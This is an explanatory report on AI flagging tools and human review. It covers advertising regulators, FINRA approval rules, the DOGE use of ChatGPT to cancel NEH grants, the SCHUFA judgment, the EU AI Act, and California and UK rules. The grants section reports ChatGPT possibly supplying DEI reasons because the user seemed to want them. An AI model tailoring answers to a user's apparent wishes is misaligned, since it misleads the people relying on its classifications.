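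A model can flag an ad that says "carbon neutral" without mentioning offsets or emission cuts, because this kind of breach is visible in the ad itself. A reviewer can confirm the flag quickly, unless the model has overlooked an explanation in the video or caption.

Suppose the company changes the line to "Carbon neutral shipping, achieved with verified offsets". This fixes the omission, so the model should drop this flag. But whether the new line is true depends on how the company calculated its emissions and what credits it bought. Another company could use the same line without buying any credits, and a model that read only the two ads couldn't tell which company had bought them.

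The Adidas ruling depended on evidence of this kind. Adidas advertised "Recycled Running Shoes" and argued that readers would expect the shoes to contain some recycled material. The ASA thought readers would expect them to be entirely recycled, and Adidas had not shown that they were, according to Mondaq's *ASA Rulings Target Fashion Retailers’ Environmental Product Claims*. The ASA first had to decide what the words would mean to a customer and then whether the evidence supported that meaning. The advertiser has to supply the evidence, so the ASA did not need to examine the shoes itself.

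### Approval before publication

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US broker-dealers, which buy and sell securities for customers or themselves. Its Rule 2210 covers their communications with the public. A "retail communication" is written or electronic material that a firm makes available to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A registered principal, a supervisor qualified and registered with FINRA for that role, must approve most retail communications before the firm uses them or files them with FINRA, whichever comes first. The firm must keep a record of who approved them and when.

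Posts in interactive online forums don't need approval in advance, and neither does material that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services. The firm still has to supervise both.

Under the rule, a principal must approve every retail communication it covers before the firm publishes it, whether or not a model has flagged it. A firm may run drafts through a model first. The model could highlight "guaranteed", look for missing risk warnings or compare a brochure's figures with those in the fund's documents, and the writer could fix any problems before the principal sees the draft. But the firm can't send the principal only the flagged drafts and publish the rest.

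This gives the principal a chance to catch what the model missed, a chance ASA specialists don't have with most unflagged ads. The benefit depends on the principal reading unflagged drafts as carefully as flagged ones. A principal who sees 50 drafts a day may well start to treat "no flags" as a reason to sign, which would make the review nominal.

FINRA has not relaxed the requirement for generative AI. In 2024 it told firms that its rules are technologically neutral and that a firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or a model produces them. FINRA's *2025 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* found that firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and using it mostly for internal work, such as summarising documents. The 2026 edition has a separate section on generative AI, which suggests that firms test their models, log prompts and outputs, record which model version they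 used, and have people check outputs for errors and bias. It also warns that AI agents may act without a person's validation or approval.

If the model misses a misleading claim and the principal approves it, the firm is liable to FINRA for the breach. The principal may also face discipline for poor supervision. FINRA can't discipline a software supplier that isn't a member, though the firm may have a claim against the supplier under their contract. In 2024, FINRA fined the brokerage M1 Finance $850,000 over paid influencers' promotional posts, which included misleading claims and hadn't been approved by a principal.

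British advertisers are responsible for following the code, and they can't blame a model for a breach either. If somebody complains about an ad, the fact that the ASA's system didn't flag it is no defence.

### "Guaranteed returns of 5% a year"

Suppose a marketing writer at an American brokerage puts a line containing the word "guaranteed" in an email to 10,000 customers. A model flags the word, and the principal has to decide whether the line can stay.

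The email can't use the word if the product is a fund that invests in shares, because nobody can promise what shares will earn and Rule 2210 prohibits false, exaggerated and promissory claims. If the product is a fixed annuity, a contract in which an insurer promises a set rate of interest, the word may be accurate. The principal would then want to see the contract and find out how long the rate lasts, what fees apply and what happens if the insurer fails. The email would probably need to mention these conditions, and it can go to customers only after the principal approves it.

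A simple list of banned words would also flag "Returns are not guaranteed", which is a sensible warning, and would miss "You will earn 5% every year", which makes the same promise as the original. A language model should handle both better, but it can't check whether the promise is true without the contract.

The Financial Conduct Authority regulates most investment advertising in Britain, so suppose the line appears in an online ad for gold coins, which it generally doesn't regulate. Lewis Silkin's *From AI Sweeps To Green Claims* (2026), an account of a talk with the chief executive of the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), describes gold and precious metals as an area prone to exaggerated claims, and the ASA has issued an enforcement notice about them.

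This ad goes straight to the public. The ASA's system may collect it, and a model may flag it if the ASA is monitoring that kind of ad. The CAP code requires investment ads to make clear that the investment's value can fall unless it is guaranteed, and to give details of any guarantee. A specialist can see at once that this ad gives no such details. The ASA can ask the seller to change the ad for that reason alone, or investigate whether the guarantee exists and ask the Council to rule. If the system never collects the ad, the ASA may depend on a complaint.

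### Why some flags are easier to check than others

The same claim can raise one question that a reviewer can answer from the ad and another that needs evidence from elsewhere.

| Claim or image | What the ad shows | What needs outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Gentle on the Waistline", for an alcoholic drink | A prohibited health claim | Nothing |
| "Alcohol free" beer | Whether the ad states the alcohol content clearly | Whether the stated figure is right |
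| A person drinking | Whether the person seems under 25 | Whether the person is under 25 |
| "Carbon neutral shipping" | Whether the ad explains the basis of the claim | Whether the offsets cover the emissions |
| "Recycled Running Shoes" | Whether the ad limits the claim to part of the shoe | What the shoes contain |
| "Guaranteed returns of 5% a year" | Whether the ad gives the terms of the guarantee | Whether the guarantee exists |

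Flags in the middle column can be much easier to verify than flags on tone. Two reviewers will rarely disagree about whether an alcohol-free beer ad gives the alcohol content. They may disagree about whether the figure is prominent enough, but even that is a narrower question than whether a comment is rude, on which the annotators in the Bluesky audit disagreed.

Other advertising rules are as subjective as tone. One mocked-up ad in the ASA's alcohol report has the line "The night of your life" and shows flying underwear and a cartoon animal. The model classified it as linking alcohol with sexual success and as something that might appeal to children. The experts agreed only that it raised concerns that would probably need further investigation. They know from the written rules what to look for, but they still have to judge the impression the ad would make.

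Flags in the last column are harder to verify than most tone flags, because rereading the ad doesn't help. An editor deciding whether "brilliant" is promotional has the sentence and usually the article around it, but a reviewer checking whether a shoe is recycled needs records from the manufacturer, which may take weeks to arrive. Those records can settle the matter, though, whereas a third opinion on a rude comment may only add to the disagreement.

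It would be better for the model to prompt the writer for evidence than to suggest new wording, as with "abrasive" in an appraisal. If a promotion uses the word "guaranteed", the model could prompt the writer for the contract.

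## Humanities grants screened by a chatbot

In March 2025, two US government employees used ChatGPT to screen humanities grants, asking whether each one related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They gave it no rule to apply, whereas a stockbroker whose draft is flagged can look up the rule it may have broken. In the first days of April, the two employees cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

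The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that Congress created in 1965 to support work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. The two employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up that January to cut spending. Scholarly associations, a writers' organisation and individual grantees sued. McMahon, the federal judge in New York who heard the case, ruled in their favour on 7 May 2026. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

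### From one question to 1,477 cancellations

An application to the NEH normally goes through expert panels, the agency's staff and a council that includes 26 private citizens before the chair decides. The agency very rarely cancelled grants. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember it happening only a couple of times, when recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

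In January 2025, executive orders required agencies to end DEI grants and the funding of "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In mid-March they sent the ratings to Fox and Cavanaugh.

Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and had sorted grants under headings that included "Craziest Grants". According to McMahon, he then looked through grants that the staff had rated as not applicable for more that DOGE could cancel. He pasted each grant's short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual reply of under 120 characters that began with yes or no and gave a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified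 that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

GO Magazine's *Lawsuit Reveals DOGE Bros Used ChatGPT To Cancel LGBTQ Grants* gives the number of descriptions as 1,162, which matches the number of spreadsheet rows McMahon cites. ChatGPT did not receive the applications or the experts' reviews, and Fox and Cavanaugh didn't read them either. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at each grant's description, its size and whether any money was left to pay.

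Techdirt's *Turns Out The DOGE Bros Who Killed Humanities Grants Are Kinda Sensitive* gives a longer version of the prompt, which also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Two answers in the court record contain these phrases, so either Fox did not always use this version or ChatGPT did not follow part of it. One of the two is also well over 120 characters. These slips are harmless in themselves, but they suggest nobody was checking the output closely.

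Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into spreadsheets with a yes-or-no column and a column headed "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the staff's ratings. The final lists had about 1,477 grants to cancel and about 40 to keep, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. McMahon attributes 1,057 of the cancellations to the DEI label. That figure may differ from the number of times ChatGPT answered yes, because the lists also used the staff's ratings.

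On these figures, grants that had not been labelled as DEI were hardly safer, since DOGE cancelled about 420 of roughly 460, or 91%. Many seem to have been on the list because the previous administration had awarded them. According to a filing by the grantees, quoted in Techdirt's *DOGE Bro’s Grant Review Process Was Literally Just Asking ChatGPT*, a grant that Fox and Cavanaugh considered "wasteful" could move to the keep list only if it related to one of two patriotic projects, "America 250" and the "Garden of Heroes".

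### Who could take a grant off the list

By law, the NEH's chair has authority over its grants, and Michael McDonald was acting chair at the time. On 31 March, Fox wrote to him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and asked him to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not pressured them and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

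McDonald tried to save some grants the next day. He wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the "DEI Rationale" made clear that it had no DEI component. But he added, "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales.

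DOGE staff drafted the cancellation letters, typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the end and sent them from an email address outside the NEH.

McDonald had the legal authority to make the final decision and had found some of ChatGPT's rationales unconvincing, but in practice he couldn't save a grant. Fox and Cavanaugh could have saved one, but McMahon found no evidence that they had seriously checked whether the rationales made sense. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

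A careful reviewer who shared the model's view would have kept none of the grants it flagged, so the lack of disagreements doesn't prove that the review was only nominal. Fox defended several of the flags under oath, but some others were so weak that it is hard to believe anyone read them and agreed.

They had time for a basic check. Reading the descriptions and rationales of all 1,057 grants, at ten minutes per grant, would have taken about 176 hours, or 11 working days for each of two people. They had about three weeks between their first meeting with the NEH and the cancellations. Reading the full applications would have taken much longer. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE generally tried to act quickly so that government employees could not stall.

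The grantees had no chance to point out mistakes before the letters went out. The letters did not mention ChatGPT or explain the decision on any individual grant, so a museum didn't know there was a flag to dispute. One version said that the grant no longer fitted the agency's needs and priorities, and that exceptional circumstances ruled out the usual notification process.

The flags became public only through the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. After McMahon ruled in December 2025 that this record was incomplete, the government produced about 3,700 more. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the groups that sued, now lists a spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers among the case documents on its website.

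### What ChatGPT flagged

Some of the flags in the court record are plainly wrong, while others depend on what DEI means.

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for answering yes | Problem with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| A pavilion for a whale skeleton at a whaling museum | It would create an "inclusive and impactful experience" | "Inclusive" described the visit, not the subject |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops concert recordings | It would share "valuable cultural heritage" | The reason identifies no disadvantaged group |
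| Repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture | The Dutch settlers were not a marginalised group |
| A history of plastics in American cities | The plastics industry had influenced city officials | The reason has no apparent link to DEI |
| A way to digitise old books with movable flaps | It would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts" | McDonald said this mischaracterised the project |
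| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre of Black Americans | The event had affected Black civil rights | Fox thought the flag was right, but McDonald didn't |

Several of these mistakes seem to come from single words. An applicant who wrote that an exhibition would be "inclusive" may only have meant that everyone could enjoy it.

ChatGPT also treated similar projects differently. It answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and no for a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read literature about war. Its explanation for the second answer was that the project focused on veterans, but the first project did too.

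These examples can't show how often ChatGPT was wrong, because McMahon chose them to illustrate legal points, and the oddest flags were the most useful for that. To estimate the precision of the flags, someone would first have to decide what counts as DEI, which Fox never did.

### Relating to a subject and breaking a rule

Fox's question was much broader than the instructions he was supposed to be carrying out. One executive order told agencies to identify grantees that had received money "to provide or advance" DEI. The NEH's staff had rated grants by how far they promoted it. A project can relate to DEI without doing either. A book attacking diversity programmes relates to DEI as much as one defending them, and so does a neutral history.

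The words "at all" made the question broader still, because even a faint connection was enough for a yes.

A low threshold is especially unhelpful for humanities grants, because most concern a people, a culture or a period of history. Congress also told the NEH to support work that reflects the "diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minority and tribal communities. Asking whether a project had any connection to diversity was therefore bound to flag many of the projects the agency was supposed to fund.

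Suppose that 100 of 1,000 grants pay for the kind of programme an order targets, and that 700, including those 100, have some connection to diversity. A model that flags exactly those 700 has answered the question "Does this relate at all to DEI?" correctly every time, but only 14% of its flags are on grants the order targets. A better model would not help, because the question is too broad.

An agency that asks a model whether a grant breaks a rule has to specify what the rule forbids. For example, it could ask whether a project spends grant money on diversity training for staff, and require the model to quote the sentence that shows this. A reviewer could check the quotation in seconds. ChatGPT probably could not have found such a sentence in the description of the whale pavilion. The rule might still be unlawful, but people could see what it was and argue about it.

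Using a model to find texts on a subject can be a sensible first step. The UK's advertising regulator used models to find environmental claims and left its specialists to judge them, whereas DOGE treated the chatbot's matches as the judgment itself.

The reply format may also have caused errors. ChatGPT had to write yes or no before its explanation, so the explanation could only justify an answer already given. The format also had no option for descriptions that were too short to judge. Fox testified that he used ChatGPT "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, and McMahon suggests that it may have supplied reasons because the user seemed to want them. This is possible, but ChatGPT did answer no to some descriptions. Running the same descriptions through a more neutral question would help show whether the wording affected the answers.

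### Two accounts of the human role

The government argued that the cancellations were a lawful way to carry out the president's directives, end DEI grants and reduce spending, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". He testified that the executive order was "the lens" for the review, The Advocate reported. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". He also said the president had instructed the agency to cooperate with DOGE, and he supported the aim of aligning its work with the executive order, according to The Preamble's *ChatGPT Killed $100 Million in Grants*.

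On this account, an agency head who agreed with the policy approved a list that DOGE had prepared with the help of a tool. But the government also argued that if any grants had been classified by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that people had made the decisions.

The grantees said DOGE had taken control of the agency and cancelled their grants in bulk, without considering each one. The American Historical Association's *Memo of law in support of motion for summary judgment* (2026) argued that Fox and Cavanaugh chose which grants to cancel based on DEI, race, gender and political affiliation, and that DOGE then drafted and sent the letters.

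The evidence on who decided strongly favours the grantees. McDonald wrote in an email on 1 April, before anyone had sued, that the decision was DOGE's. When he testified, he could not explain why some grants had survived when similar ones had not. Two other NEH officials told grantees at the time that DOGE had cancelled their awards. McDonald may well have supported the policy, but that doesn't mean he chose which grants to cancel.

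### What the court decided

McMahon had temporarily blocked the cancellations in 2025. In May 2026 she ruled that they were unlawful on three grounds.

The first was that DOGE had no authority over the grants. Congress had given the NEH's chair the power to award them and to deal with grantees who misused them, and an executive order could not give DOGE that power. McDonald's name on the letters made no difference, because he had not made the decisions.

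McMahon also found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment right to free speech. The government may choose its own message and need not pay for every kind of speech. But NEH grants support the grantees' own speech, and the government may not withdraw them because it dislikes the views it thinks they express. She held that cancelling grants because of their association with the Biden administration was also unconstitutional.

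The third ground was equal protection under the Fifth Amendment. Fox's search terms and many of ChatGPT's rationales singled out projects because they concerned a particular race, religion or sex. When a lawyer asked Fox why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, he answered, "It's focused on a singular race." The government had to meet a demanding legal test to justify such classifications, and McMahon found that it fell far short.

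The government must withdraw the cancellation letters, but the order does not require it to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The Miami Herald reports that the ruling also bars the government from cutting other grants for the reasons McMahon rejected. When the decision came out, it was unclear whether the government would appeal.

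### Did it matter that DOGE used a model?

The cancellations would have been unlawful even without ChatGPT. DOGE would have lacked authority even if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application. McMahon had also found in 2025, before anyone had told the court about ChatGPT, that the grantees would probably win on free speech.

More accurate flags would not have made removing the grants lawful either. McMahon called many of the classifications incoherent, but wrote that what mattered was the deliberate attempt to remove grants for the ideas they seemed to express.

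ChatGPT mattered mainly because it left written evidence of why grants were flagged, whereas an official who cancels a grant after skimming its description may leave no record of the reason. The spreadsheets contained the question and a reason for each answer, and Fox had copied the reasons word for word. McMahon found that, for hundreds of grants, these reasons showed ChatGPT had flagged the grant solely because it involved a particular race, sex or other protected characteristic. Fox testified that he had done nothing to prevent this.

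The ruling also held that the government could not blame ChatGPT in this case, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. McMahon compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and says that ChatGPT wrote them. She held that once officials use a model's classifications in an official action, the Constitution treats those classifications as the government's own.

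The grantees also claimed that the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act because nobody had considered the grants individually. The poor quality of the flags might have mattered most to that claim, but McMahon did not decide it, partly because recent Supreme Court orders had left unclear whether her court could hear it. She therefore did not rule on whether an agency breaks the law merely by relying on a model's flags without checking them.

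## What the law counts as a human decision

The EU's highest court has ruled on when a model's output can itself count as the decision. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private company that scores people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong.

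SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers decided whom to lend to. Anyone who sells or runs an advisory model could make the same defence.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on that score.

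### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban that applies whether or not the person objects. The ban does not apply if an organisation needs the decision for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

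Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, the decision rests only on automated processing, and it has a serious effect. SCHUFA plainly calculated its scores automatically. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court thought the word was broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. To assess the effect, the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

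The Court also considered the consequences of the narrower reading, in which only the bank's refusal is a decision. OQ would then have no right to have SCHUFA explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank couldn't explain the score either, since it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court would probably have reached the same result even if a bank employee had signed each refusal, because its decision turned on how far the score determined the outcome. However, Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that the Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. A company whose customers often don't follow its scores could argue that its case is different.

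### From loans to appraisals and drafts

Suppose a software supplier scores a company's employees on their work, and the company dismisses nearly everyone who scores below 40. The supplier's position is close to SCHUFA's. The score is about a person and all but determines whether she keeps her job, and her employer may be unable to explain it because the supplier keeps the method secret.

The comparison is weaker if the employer runs the model itself. The employee knows whom to ask, and the employer can find out how the model works, so the Court's worry about a gap in protection applies much less. The employee could still argue that the model's output determined the outcome, but she would rely more on the Court's broad reading of "decision".

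The comparison is even weaker for a model that scores a draft. Wikipedia's Tone Check assesses a passage, not its writer, who can decline the suggestion, as newcomers often did in its trial. Removing an adjective from an article also matters far less than refusing someone a loan. The comparison would be stronger if an employer counted the flags on each person's emails and used the total to set bonuses.

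The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The managers in Lin and colleagues' study used an algorithm's low ratings less than half the time, well short of "almost all cases". Even a high rate can overstate a score's influence. If a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores, but would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their income, the score has changed only five outcomes. An organisation can measure how much its model affects decisions by having staff judge a sample of cases without the output and comparing the results.

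### Polishing tone under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems by how risky their use is. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating workers' performance and making decisions about promotion or dismissal. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

The exemption covers a system meant to improve the result of work a person has already completed. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the example of improving the language of a document someone has already drafted, such as its "professional tone" (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*). According to the recital, the risk is lower because such a system adds only "an additional layer to a human activity" (copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

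A tool that polishes a finished appraisal fits this example closely, if it belongs on the high-risk list at all. Its influence on the rating may well be small, but the recital doesn't mention the risk that smoother wording will hide an unfair rating, as when "abrasive" becomes "has a direct style".

The word "completed" also matters, because a flag that appears after the manager chooses a rating fits the exemption better than one that appears before. Earlier flags can do the most good, so the Act makes the less useful design easier to sell.

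Article 6(3) also exempts systems that detect patterns in decisions, or departures from earlier patterns, as long as they are not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. The recital's example is a tool that checks afterwards whether a teacher has strayed from their usual grading. (The other exemptions are for narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting documents, and for preparatory work.)

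None of these exemptions applies if a listed system profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, and the GDPR's definition mentions performance at work. The exception makes sense because the exemptions are based on the assumption that a person has assessed the case and the system only tidies up or checks the work. A profiling system makes its own assessment, which can affect the result even if the system's formal role is minor.

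A tool that estimates what rating an employee deserves is therefore profiling her. A tool that only reports that a manager gave an average of 4 this year and 3 last year is harder to classify. It doesn't evaluate the employees being rated, but someone could argue that it evaluates the manager. If that always counted as profiling, the teacher example would make little sense, since checking a teacher's grading evaluates the teacher in much the same way. An employer that wants the exemption is probably safest with a tool that compares totals and never suggests a rating for anyone.

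### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, notice malfunctions, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

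These are sensible requirements, but awareness is a weak protection. In the hiring experiment, a severely biased AI swayed even people who rated its advice as poor. Article 14 also deals mostly with what reviewers are able to do. Even if a supplier provides an override button and a clear explanation of the output, reviewers may still accept everything.

The duties for systems used in employment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. An employer that uses a high-risk rating tool in the EU today must follow the GDPR, but not yet Article 14.

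### California and the UK define human involvement

In California, the state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), has written a definition of human involvement into its rules. Under the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a reviewer must

- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision,
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision, and
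- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any of these is missing, the business is using "automated decisionmaking technology". The rules impose duties on a business that uses this technology for a significant decision, such as one about hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal. They exclude spellcheckers that do not replace human decisions, and a tone checker should fall outside them too if a manager really considers its suggestions.

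According to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*, a business covered by the rules must tell people in advance how it will use the technology. The notice must also explain how they can opt out or, where an exception applies, appeal to a human reviewer. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

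The CPPA's earlier *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) was much broader. It covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. Like the CJEU's approach, this test depended on how much weight the score carried. The final rules dropped it, so the same score can now fall outside regulation if the reviewer analyses it properly, however much it influences the result.

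Under the UK's shorter test, in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision came from profiling. It also lets ministers specify cases that do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. This part of the Act came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

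The same section of the Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an official could have rejected the recommendation but never looked at it. Parliament's use of "meaningful" for everyone else suggests that it expected more than an opportunity.

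In a 2019 post, the ICO, the data protection regulator, said that reviewers should weigh up a system's recommendation, look at all the data that went into it and take other factors into account, rather than routinely applying the recommendation. This guidance is close to California's second requirement, but it is not part of the Act.

A UK organisation can usually make a significant decision that is solely automated, but it has to inform the person, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. UK courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, because the CJEU gave it after Brexit.

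California and the UK therefore focus on what the reviewer does, whereas the CJEU considered whether the score played a determining role in the outcome. These tests can give different results. A reviewer who studies every case and agrees with the model each time is meaningfully involved, but the model might still play a determining role. A reviewer who accepts half the flags at random gives the model much less control over the outcome, but has not done the analysis California requires.

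### A rating changed in six seconds

Suppose a manager gives an employee a rating of 4 out of 5. The employer's tool compares the rating with the written appraisal, the employee's sales and her colleagues' ratings, flags it as out of line and suggests 3. Six seconds later the manager changes the rating to 3, which reduces the employee's bonus.

| Law | What matters most | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
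| GDPR after SCHUFA | How far such flags determine ratings, and how much a rating affects her | Possibly an automated decision, if managers nearly always accept the flags |
| EU AI Act | Whether the tool evaluates her | High-risk, with oversight duties from December 2027 |
| California's privacy rules | Whether the manager analysed the flag and other relevant information | Probably an automated decision, unless the manager had already done so |
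| UK law | Whether the manager's involvement was meaningful | Probably an automated decision, if the bonus matters enough |

Under the AI Act, the tool is high-risk because it profiles the worker by estimating the rating she deserves. It would still be high-risk if the manager spent an hour on the flag instead of six seconds.

Under the other laws, the employer has a reasonable defence. The manager had written her appraisal that morning and knew her work, so perhaps six seconds were enough. He may have been hesitating between 3 and 4 all along and used the flag to decide. The time he took doesn't show whether he considered the rating or just clicked on what the tool suggested.

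The manager had considered her work and rated it 4, which is a problem for the employer. Unless he can say why he changed his mind, there is no sign that anyone judged her work to be worth a 3. If he had dismissed the flag in six seconds, the final rating would have been the one he had thought about, and it would be hard to call that decision automated. A quick decision is therefore much more suspicious when a reviewer accepts a flag than when he dismisses it.

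The employer could ask the manager for one line on why he kept or changed the rating, which would be better evidence than the time. Somebody can check a reason like "Her largest sale belonged to a colleague", whereas "Adjusted for consistency" only repeats the flag.

California has since added another law, signed on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. It includes systems whose scores or recommendations only assist a human decision, so it would cover the rating tool. But a smaller bonus is probably not discipline, so the law would matter mainly if the employer later dismissed her because of the rating.

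If the employer relied primarily on the tool to dismiss her, a person would have to corroborate the decision, and the employer would have to tell her in writing that this had happened. If the reviewer couldn't corroborate the output or found it misleading, the employer couldn't use it. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Employers therefore have a strong reason to keep records of what reviewers looked at.

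A weakness of the law is that it lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If the sales system had credited an employee's best sale to someone else, the tool's output would rest on sales figures that were too low, and the reviewer would confirm it from the same figures. The reviewer would be more likely to find the mistake by looking at her work or talking to her supervisor, which the law allows but does not require.

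### Do oversight duties protect people?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they may do more harm than good. He gives evidence that people generally can't do what the policies expect, such as spot a model's mistakes. The policies make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system, because it can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that reviewer, who may have had little time and no means of checking the output.

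The first part of this argument is too strong as a general claim. Vaccaro, Berger and their colleagues showed that people often do better with AI than alone, and that they may reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. Oversight seems to fail most badly when a reviewer has no independent way to tell that the model is wrong, such as when choosing between equally good job candidates.

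The claim that human review can make a poor system look acceptable has better support. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the ICO found that many employers described their recruitment tools as support for human decisions when often no human was meaningfully involved. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently.

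The law gives employers a reason to emphasise the human role. As the ICO explains, they can either include meaningful human involvement, which takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions, or leave it out and provide the safeguards those rules require. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 100 applicants and a conscientious reviewer reverses 40 of the rejections. The other 60 applicants have no right under these rules to contest the result, because the review was meaningful. Without the review, all 100 would have been rejected but could have contested the decision. The 60 still have other protections, such as discrimination law, but the review removed the most direct one.

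SB 947 partly avoids this problem because human review adds to the employee's other protections and does not cancel them. If an employer relies primarily on a system, the employee must get a notice and can ask for a description of her data, even though a person has corroborated the decision.

The main reply to Green is that oversight duties make someone answerable. Without a named reviewer, an employee who asks why her rating fell may hear only that the system suggested it. A reviewer who must sign can refuse, and may later have to explain the decision, as when FINRA disciplines a principal who approved a misleading promotion. The reply is convincing where the reviewer has real power and enough time. A junior employee with 200 flags to clear by Friday is easy to blame but can't change the model, the threshold or the deadline.

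An organisation can also be held responsible when it has no oversight duty, as the government was for ChatGPT's classifications in the humanities grants case. The law could therefore hold the organisation responsible and treat human review as one method it may use, provided it can show the method works.

Green proposes something similar. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need approval. For a flagging tool, a test with planted errors could supply the evidence about oversight.

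The AI Act requires public authorities to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, according to an introductory note, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The assessment must describe the planned human oversight, but the Act does not require the authority to test whether its reviewers would notice a wrong flag.
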